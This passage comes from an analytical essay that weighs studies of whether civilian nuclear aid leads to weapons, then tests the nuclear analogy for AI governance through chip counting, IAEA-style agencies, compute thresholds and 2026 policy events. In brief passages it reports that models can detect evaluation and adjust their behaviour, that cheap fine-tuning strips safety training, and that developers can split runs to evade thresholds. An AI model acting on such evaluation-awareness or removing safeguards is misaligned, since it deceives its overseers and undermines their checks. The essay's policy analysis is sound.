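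The more serious problem is that cause and effect could run the other way. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help, and the dissertation itself finds that countries pursuing weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology. Fuhrmann tried to address this by estimating two equations together, one for aid and one for weapons, and aid still had a positive effect. But this method works only if some of the factors that attract aid don't directly affect whether a government wants a bomb. One factor he used was rivalry with the United States or the Soviet Union, which could itself make a government want nuclear weapons.

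Suppliers also choose whom to help. In separate research, Fuhrmann found that they favoured allies and enemies of their enemies, and that democratic suppliers also favoured other democracies. A country with a dangerous neighbour may therefore receive more aid and also have more reason to want a bomb. Fuhrmann's models partly account for this by including rivalries and military disputes, but a yes-or-no variable for rivalry is a crude measure of how threatened a government feels.

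*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, looked at help from the IAEA instead of from individual governments. According to Miller's summary, it found that countries receiving the agency's technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. However, a government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for this help, so the same doubt about cause and effect applies.

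In *Correspondence*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) published responses to Fuhrmann's article. Kroenig's research focuses on what he calls sensitive assistance, meaning help with weapon design, weapons-usable material, or plants for enrichment or reprocessing. In his dissertation, Fuhrmann agrees that such help makes a country more likely to acquire a weapon, but he finds no consistent sign that it prompts a government to start pursuing one. After he accounted for sensitive assistance, agreements on ordinary nuclear cooperation still raised the likelihood of both pursuit and acquisition.

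### Do power stations raise the risk?

Miller counted a country as having an energy programme only if it had a power reactor in operation or under construction. Twenty-eight countries had such a programme at some time between 1945 and 2009 without pursuing weapons. Only five countries started an energy programme before a weapons programme: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina had a working power reactor when its weapons programme began, and scholars disagree about whether it ever intended to build a bomb.

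He then compared the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme from 1954 to 2000. It was 0.17 percent for countries with an operating power reactor and 0.25 percent for the rest. When he also counted reactors under construction, the order reversed, with 0.51 percent for countries with an energy programme and 0.20 percent for those without. These percentages are based on only about 15 starts in almost 6,200 country-years. In the second comparison, four of the 15 were in countries with energy programmes, so recoding a single country can change the result. In Miller's simplest regression, the apparent link was close to significant (p = 0.09), but it weakened (p = 0.26) when he left out Iran, whose half-built power station at Bushehr stood idle when its weapons work began.

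Countries with power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which itself makes a bomb easier to build. Miller ran nine regressions with different measures and controls. He could not reliably distinguish the effect of energy programmes from zero in any of them, and seven of the estimates were negative. In the model that allowed for wealth and industry and included reactors under construction, an energy programme raised the odds of pursuing weapons by 40 percent, while industrial capacity multiplied them by more than seven.

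Among countries that pursued weapons from 1954 onwards, four of the nine with energy programmes acquired them, as did three of the eight without. Miller counts North Korea among those without because it had no power station in operation or under construction when it tested in 2006. Satellite images from the early 2000s showed no power lines connected to its reactors. If he had counted it among the countries with energy programmes, the success rates would have been 50 percent with a programme and under 30 percent without, a wider gap but still not a statistically significant one.

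### Are detection and sanctions the reason?

Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes it technically easier to build a bomb. He argues that political obstacles offset this advantage, because outsiders watch a country with such a programme more closely and the country has more to lose from sanctions.

To test the first obstacle, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 percent of assessments of countries with power reactors built or under construction, and in 52 percent of the others. They overestimated it in 48 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second. They were therefore correct in about 37 percent of assessments of countries with power reactors and 33 percent of the others, which means they were more suspicious of countries with reactors but hardly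 better informed about them. Suspicion can be enough to bring pressure on a government, but it also produces false alarms.

Countries pursuing weapons faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years if they had a nuclear energy programme and in 9 percent if they did not. Miller concedes that American sanctions alone have not been very effective at forcing governments to end weapons programmes. He expects them to be more effective at delaying programmes or at deterring governments that depend on foreign fuel.

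Taiwan is his clearest example. When its officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about their nuclear programme, most thought they had to accept, because nuclear power would soon supply half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. In Sweden, the power reactors that might have supplied the plutonium contained American heavy water, and using them for weapons would have violated the spirit of an agreement with Washington. After North Korea's 2006 test, Japan's nuclear industry opposed even discussing a bomb because it feared that the discussion would harm plans for reprocessing. The companies that want Japan to separate plutonium therefore have a commercial reason to oppose its use in weapons.

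Counting South Korea, all four governments were American allies or friends, which Miller acknowledges makes them easy cases. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa acquired weapons while they had energy programmes. The United States never threatened France with sanctions. It waived those on India and Pakistan when other interests seemed more important, and South Africa's leaders expected sanctions to continue anyway because of apartheid.

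The argument also depends on suppliers' willingness to cut off trade. By 2017, American companies had won contracts for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide. Miller thought Washington could use other forms of pressure, such as access to its financial system, and advised it to export more reactors. He opposed insisting on the "gold standard" because buyers could go to Russia instead. Supporters of the Saudi agreement can cite this advice. But Miller also wanted the United States to use quieter pressure to stop enrichment and reprocessing from spreading, which is hard to reconcile with the agreement's written path to an enrichment plant.

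### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what Miller and Fuhrmann count as civilian. Miller leaves out research reactors, so CIRUS, Osirak and Arak do not count as energy programmes. He has a reason, since dozens of countries have research reactors and the public debate is mostly about power stations. But his result therefore offers little reassurance about the kind of reactor that produced India's first plutonium. Fuhrmann's measure is too broad, because it includes agreements that may have led to very little. More than 20 countries signed nuclear power agreements but never began to build a power reactor.

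The number of agreements is also an odd measure of capability. By 2000 India had received only 39, far fewer than Italy, Belgium or Canada, while Japan had received 122. A single agreement that supplies a reactor and trains the people who run it can matter more than a dozen agreements to exchange information.

Researchers also have to decide when a weapons programme began. In one of the two datasets that Fuhrmann used, India pursued weapons continuously from 1964, while in the other it stopped in 1965 and resumed in 1972. Historians of the Indian programme disagree in much the same way. The second dataset counts Sweden as pursuing weapons from 1946 to 1969, but Miller's main source says Sweden only explored the idea. These are reasonable judgements about ambiguous histories, but there are so few programmes that each judgement affects the results.

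Selection could distort Miller's findings as well. If the United States kept power reactors away from the countries most likely to misuse them, the reactors would appear to carry a lower risk of proliferation than they do. He found only one case where it succeeded, Libya, which had already started a weapons programme. It is harder to rule out that governments willing to rely on foreign fuel for decades were less interested in a bomb to begin with.

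Both findings can be true, since early foreign help may build up skills and ambitions, while a large power industry later gives a government something to lose. Miller's conclusion is somewhat better supported as a warning against assuming that power stations usually lead to bombs. But only four weapons programmes started in countries with energy programmes, too few for any method to distinguish a 40 percent increase in risk from no increase. Researchers have proposed more than 30 supposedly significant causes of proliferation, far too many to tell apart with so few programmes.

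Neither author counts hedging as an outcome, so Japan appears in these datasets as a country without a weapons programme, although it has enough separated plutonium for a large arsenal. Miller reports that 21 countries, 15 of them with energy programmes, have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons. He argues that a country with only the ability to build a bomb cannot start a nuclear war. That is true, but North Korea's fuel rods were also only a potential source of weapons until 2003.

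### When inspection reveals too little or too much

If outside pressure keeps civilian programmes peaceful, other governments need to know when to apply it. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains why governments can agree on inspections for some dual-use technologies but not others. Inspections have to reveal enough to expose a violation without revealing secrets unrelated to the agreement.

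How much inspection is needed depends on distinguishability, or how easy it is to tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by how similar the military and civilian versions of a technology are in appearance, development and operation, and by how fast an owner could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but an enrichment plant for reactor fuel looks much like one for bombs.

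The harm an inspection does depends on integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector looking for a banned drone in a factory may also learn about many other military and commercial drones. These two features combine to give four situations.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range rockets after 1970) | Close inspection necessary but tolerable (nuclear technology) |
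| **Many uses** | Intelligence or limited inspection is enough (warships) | "Dead zone" where agreements fail (anti-satellite weapons) |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies. Some changed over time, so they counted 29 episodes in all. They found strong support in 23, moderate support in one and neither support nor contradiction in five. Rockets are a good example of a technology that changed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as its missiles. American negotiators therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

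Early satellites had few uses, but by the 1980s armies and businesses relied on them. A spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also disable one. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a full ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections might reveal too much. Talks on a ban failed repeatedly.

Peaceful and military nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart. An American intelligence estimate of 1963 described the early part of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". But nuclear plants do a few specialised jobs and usually stand apart from other industry, so inspecting them reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they did not raise any wider military danger. They also saw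 an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

The evidence is broad, but Vaynman and Volpe assigned the ratings themselves, knowing how each negotiation had ended. They also treat nuclear technology from 1945 to 2020 as a single episode, although reactors are much easier to inspect than reprocessing plants. The theory assumes other things are equal, so a refusal for political reasons does not count against it.

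### The theory applied to Japan and North Korea

Japan fits the theory well. A civilian reprocessing plant is hard to distinguish from a military one, so the theory predicts close inspection, and few national industries accept as much inspection as Japan's does at Rokkasho. Inspections put few secrets at risk because Japan has no nuclear weapons work for inspectors to find. But Japan is an easy test of the theory, because it also needed American consent to reprocess and had strong reasons to reassure its neighbours, either of which could explain its openness.

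Inspectors know what the Rokkasho plant does, but they cannot measure its plutonium accurately enough to notice a small loss from the accounts alone. They also cannot learn, however much access they have, what a future government might do with the stock. These uncertainties have little to do with distinguishability as Vaynman and Volpe define it, and they mean that inspection can reveal too little even when the state hides nothing.

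North Korea is a harder test of the theory. It admitted inspectors to its reactor and reprocessing plant in 1992, as one would expect for a technology with few other uses. It then refused access to two suspected waste sites because they were military. This appears to be the disclosure problem that the theory describes, and it shows that integration depends partly on where a government puts its buildings, since even a specialised technology can share a site with the army.

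However, North Korea also refused in 1994 to let inspectors set aside selected fuel rods, from which they could have learned about its past plutonium production but nothing about its army. The most likely explanation for both refusals is that North Korea wanted to hide a violation. Vaynman and Volpe's theory is about the secrets an honest government risks revealing when it opens its plants to inspectors, so it helps to explain why most states accept nuclear inspection but not why North Korea stopped cooperating.

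## The comparison with general-purpose AI

Nuclear technology has only a few uses, which helps to explain why governments tolerate inspectors in their plants. Companies train general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous amounts of text and other data, and customers use them for many purposes, from translation to military planning. Writers who want governments to control the most capable models have nevertheless borrowed heavily from nuclear history.

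### Who draws the comparison, and for what

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some cover the years between the discovery of fission and the 1946 control plan, when scientists and officials first tried to govern the technology. Others borrow ideas about deterrence and arms races. Many propose treaties or international bodies, often modeled on the IAEA. The newest works examine how national regulators keep nuclear power stations safe and who pays after an accident. In 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also called for an oversight body similar to the IAEA.

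These writers often draw different lessons from the same events. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed, and found that his success was limited or ambiguous. Toby Ord is more sceptical of secrecy because Soviet spies infiltrated the wartime bomb project. He thinks an AI developer should not count on secrecy to give it time to make its systems safe. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage the trust that cooperation needs.

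Critics object that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the comparison to help. Hatz replies that it is useful even without close similarity, because it supplies concepts, helps people avoid repeating failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but it is less helpful to a government choosing a policy, because it counts finding out that a nuclear method would not work for AI as a success for the comparison. Hatz also selected works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations, so people who reject the comparison outright are mostly missing from the 43 works.

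### Counting chips

The most developed proposal would treat advanced computer chips somewhat as the IAEA treats plutonium. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests that governments could declare where these chips are and let inspectors verify the declarations. Inspectors would look for undeclared data centres, chips sent to undeclared places, and altered chips.

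Counting chips would not reveal what they were being used for. Baker wants chips to have built-in mechanisms, such as an activity log that would reveal tampering, so that an inspector could check whether a training run had broken the rules without seeing the data or the model. He roughly estimates that inspecting only large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. He did much of this work as a contractor for OpenAI, which such a treaty would regulate, though he writes that the views are not necessarily the company's.

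Baker is optimistic partly because of the IAEA's good record at declared plants. The failures he lists involved secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. A chip treaty would probably have the same weakness, since inspectors would do better at checking declared data centres than at finding hidden ones.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, proposing a "Compute Pause Button" with a worldwide register of chips, limits on their production, and hardware that stops a training run once it reaches a set amount of computation. The paper cites the NPT as an inspiration, but its proposal is closer to the 1946 plan, because it would forbid an operation regardless of its purpose.

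### An IAEA for AI

Someone would have to carry out the inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes Haydn Belfield's proposal for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines the IAEA and four other arrangements and concludes that strong inspection powers were vital. It contrasts the IAEA with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate and failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme.

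The IAEA cannot punish violators. Its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do. This would be a serious problem for an AI agency, because the United States and China lead the field and each has a veto in the Council. The five nuclear-weapon states also choose what to offer the IAEA for inspection, and an AI agency that copied this arrangement would have the least access to the countries that matter most.

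Most of the works in Hatz's review that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the IAEA as a model. AI changes faster than institutions usually do, private companies do much of the work, and governments lack the agreement about the danger that they had after Hiroshima. Many of these works propose combining functions from several existing bodies.

### Access in exchange for restraint

Other proposals copy the bargain behind Atoms for Peace and the NPT. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz summarises, participating countries would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict chip supplies to countries outside the group. Another proposal, "NPT+", would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI, subject to rules on its use and a system for sharing the gains.

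Such a bargain could attract countries that cannot hope to train a leading model themselves. The nuclear record suggests that suppliers should choose carefully what to share, since supplying reactor fuel gave the United States more lasting influence than training foreign specialists did. By this standard, chips are a poor source of influence because they keep working for years after the sale. Renting out computing power, or access to a model that stays in the supplier's data centre, is closer to supplying fuel because the supplier can stop at any time.

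### Testing the likeness

All three proposals depend on AI having equivalents of plutonium, reprocessing plants and inspectors' samples. Some of the nearest equivalents are much better than others.

| In the nuclear cases | Nearest equivalent in AI | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, counted in kilograms | Advanced chips | Fairly close, while training needs many of them |
| Isotope mixture of the plutonium | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Weak |
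| Reprocessing plant | Large training run | Partial |
| Traces in samples and waste | Electricity use and heat | Partial |
| A theft leaves less material behind | A copied model leaves the original intact | None |
| Governments and regulated utilities | Private developers, a few chipmakers | Partial |

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They are separate objects, so inspectors could count them as they count fuel assemblies, without the measurement errors that build up when a plant like Rokkasho handles powders and liquids. Chip production is also highly concentrated. According to Ansari, only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel could make the most advanced processors in 2023.

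It is harder to say how many chips should cause concern. European Union law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The number of chips needed to reach a total of C operations is roughly

N = C / (r × u × t)

where r is the chip's maximum speed, u the share of that speed it achieves in practice and t the length of the run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, a run of 90 days would need around 3,200 of them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that a single smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of H100s and a newer model between October 2024 and May 2025. If they cost about $30,000 each, that was more than 5,000 chips, enough to pass the European threshold.

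A fixed threshold for AI training computation also becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computation, whereas the IAEA can keep using 8 kg because the physics of plutonium does not change. Developers can also stay below a threshold by dividing the work. BLOOM, a language model, took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, and Ansari cites a RAND analysis showing that a developer could in theory have presented this as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Or a developer could train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the limit.

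The chip mechanisms that Baker relies on are not yet suitable for a treaty. Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. Metering computation on the chip might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then more countries may be making advanced chips, which would weaken the leverage needed to require the mechanisms. The most useful idea Ansari takes from the IAEA is that a seal does not have to be unbreakable if breaking it leaves evidence.

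The difference between a civilian and a military product is much harder to measure in AI than in plutonium. The isotope mixture of a plutonium sample does not settle the owner's purpose, but any inspector can measure it and get the same result. The closest equivalent for a model is a test score, and the ability to find flaws in software is useful to both defenders and attackers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adds that recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour.

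Large-scale training is the best candidate for a separate sensitive step. Most customers never need to do it, just as most countries with nuclear power never reprocess spent fuel. But reactors can generate electricity without reprocessing, whereas somebody has to train every useful model, so the world could not give up training and still have the models. A finished model can also become more dangerous through fine-tuning, a short round of further training that usually takes less than 1 percent of the original computation. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, undermined a commercial model's safety training. Safety training is a barrier to misuse, a little like the radiation around spent fuel, but the radiation lasts for generations, and the UK AI Security Institute found that people could remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

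Data centres leave physical traces, including heavy electricity use and heat that satellites can detect. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though only where the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. From outside, these traces are like the steam at Jinta, which suggests that a plant is running but does not show what it is making. Baker finds no obvious equivalent of the environmental samples that can reveal secret enrichment. Training may also become more dispersed. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on computers spread across several continents, though it is unclear whether they can keep up with the leading developers this way.

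The comparison fails completely on copying. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the owner has 8 kg less, and inspectors have at least a chance of noticing. A trained model consists of its parameters, or weights, stored in a computer file. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them. Inspectors could use chip accounts to establish that a developer had the means to train a model, but not to find out who had a copy.

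Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than critics suggest, because the IAEA already inspects plants that belong to companies. The more important difference is that governments built the first reactors and bombs and then let industry in, while AI companies developed their models and now sell them to governments. A state that wants the best model may therefore have to negotiate with the company that owns it.

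### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe briefly apply their theory to AI at the end of their article and are pessimistic about arms control. They expect military AI to look much like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code. They also expect it to spread so widely through armies and economies that governments will refuse inspections. This puts AI in the "dead zone" with anti-satellite weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superhuman AI, uses the same reasoning to conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

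Their evidence does not test this prediction, because they studied only weapons and vehicles for weapons and deliberately left out technologies that only improve other equipment. They recommend that governments try to agree on rules about behaviour instead of capabilities, but admit that others could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

In *The GPT Dilemma*, written at OpenAI, Hickey (2024) extends the theory by asking how easy it is to tell military from civilian use at each stage of a model's life. He rates this ease as low for training data and very low for algorithms, and considers computing power the most promising of the inputs. A model trained for medical diagnosis could help with battlefield triage, and one adjusted for commercial logistics could manage military supplies. The differences may be clearer once a model is part of a particular system, since an inspector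 who can't tell what a language model is for could still recognise a missile. He therefore suggests limits on specific weapon platforms.

The theory supports a more hopeful conclusion than the one its authors draw. Inspectors have to distinguish military from civilian training only if the rules treat them differently. A treaty that limited every training run above a certain size would largely remove the need to distinguish purposes, as the 1946 plan would have done for uranium mines. Inspections could still reveal secrets, because the same data centre may serve a bank and an air force. The limit would also have a serious drawback, since it would stop useful civilian models along with dangerous ones. No government has accepted such a limit.

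### Moonshot's altered model

On 24 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to publish the model's weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

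Moonshot attempted something like the redesign of the Arak reactor, which would have kept the reactor useful while making it less suitable for weapons. The redesign would have cut Arak's plutonium output by roughly five-sixths or more, depending on the estimate, while Moonshot's change lowered the model's score by only about a tenth. Test scores do not directly measure danger, and the share of tasks the model failed did double, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the altered model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, probably because writing attacks draws on the same general skill as ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve.

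The change may also be reversible, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, including on the kind of material Moonshot removed. This could take more work than getting a model to stop refusing requests, because the user would have to supply the missing knowledge. At Arak, by contrast, inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt to convert the reactor back.

The claim is also difficult to check. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) praises Moonshot's frankness but notes that outsiders could not verify the figures before the weights came out. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Outsiders can now test the altered model, but still not the version that scored 90.5 percent.

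### The rule on remote chips

American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent access to such chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

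This resembles the American consent rights in a 123 agreement, which apply to spent fuel long after the sale. In both cases Washington uses its position as a supplier to control what happens in another country. The new rule also addresses a weakness of chip accounting, since a register of chip locations would not show that a customer was using a chip from abroad.

The nuclear rules, however, offer trade in return for inspection and a promise of peaceful use. Under the chip rule, access depends mainly on the customer's nationality, and a Chinese company cannot earn it by opening its training runs to inspectors. The chip rule is therefore closer to an ordinary strategic embargo than to the NPT. A supplier of reactor fuel can also ask for the spent fuel back, but a model trained on rented chips stays with the customer when the rental ends.

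The rule could still slow Chinese developers considerably. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. Export controls may also encourage China to make better chips of its own, as the loss of Canadian help encouraged Indian engineers to finish their reactors alone.

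### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked the US government for assurances that the military would not use its model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A California court had found in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

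The request looks like the promise of peaceful use that Canada obtained from India for CIRUS. In both cases a supplier tried to limit how a customer used a technology with many uses, and the customer wanted to decide for itself. But Canada asked India to rule out all military use, while Anthropic wanted to allow some military and security uses but not others. This narrower demand may be harder to check, since a model used lawfully to summarise intelligence reports could do much the same work in a surveillance programme.

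Governments set the conditions in nuclear trade, and companies have to follow them. Here a company proposed conditions to its own government, which has powers over it that India never had over Canada. The court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Non-proliferation specialists usually see a supplier's continuing influence as an advantage, because it lets the supplier respond to misuse. A military customer understandably objects to equipment that its maker could alter or withdraw during a war. But if governments reject supplier conditions on these grounds, contracts will be a weak way to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses.

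### The cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies were testing unreleased models at the time, and they reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies restricted access to the research. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

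Withholding the cryptographic findings resembles Szilard's attempt to keep fission research quiet, or the Saudi agreement's ban on American companies transferring "restricted data". In each case, people with dangerous knowledge try to delay its spread. The consultants of 1946 estimated how long the American monopoly would last. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for the cryptographic findings, but the companies do not seem to expect them to stay secret for long. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, where any capable researcher or model might find them, and the statement concedes that "American labs are not the only research labs".

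Secrecy has a clearer purpose here than it had for the bomb, because there is a remedy, whereas no comparable step would have made plutonium harmless. Newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The two companies plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. If other organisations do the same, the secret will lose most of its value to an attacker.

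### The case against non-proliferation for AI

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not try to limit who has powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that the cost keeps falling. Because well-funded companies and states can afford to train these models, keeping the technology in few hands would take unprecedented international coordination. Malicious users could ignore licensing rules, and monitoring data centres would become less practical as training became cheaper.

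Narayanan and Kapoor also think success would be dangerous. If only a few companies could offer advanced models, those companies would gain a great deal of power, and a flaw in one model could affect everyone who relied on it. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the systems an attacker would target. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email filter can check the sender and the link.

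Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, opposes restrictions on AI models on behalf of countries that cannot train their own. Downloadable weights may be their only way to use AI without depending on a foreign company. He argues that restrictions that offered no alternative would push people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services. Developing countries made a similar complaint about the IAEA's first safeguards. Gomes still wants an international body with some of the IAEA's functions, along with checks built into chips, so he objects more to restricting models than to the nuclear comparison.

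The best reply to these critics is that delay can be useful even if control eventually fails. Supplier restrictions did not stop India or North Korea, but American pressure stopped South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant in 1976. The cryptography findings are a more recent example of useful delay, since restricting access gives defenders time to change their systems. Restriction and resilience can therefore work together. The critics' point about cost is also weaker for the newest abilities, which still require very large numbers of chips, than for those that are a year or two old.

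The reply has less force once a company has published a model's weights, because the company can no longer withhold them. Governments that want to use the delay would have to act while a model is still in training or testing, often before anyone knows exactly what it can do. How much they should restrict also depends on the threat. Software companies can repair a flaw within days or weeks, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor's approach to hacking. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would be a harder case, since vaccines and better disease surveillance take much longer to put in place.
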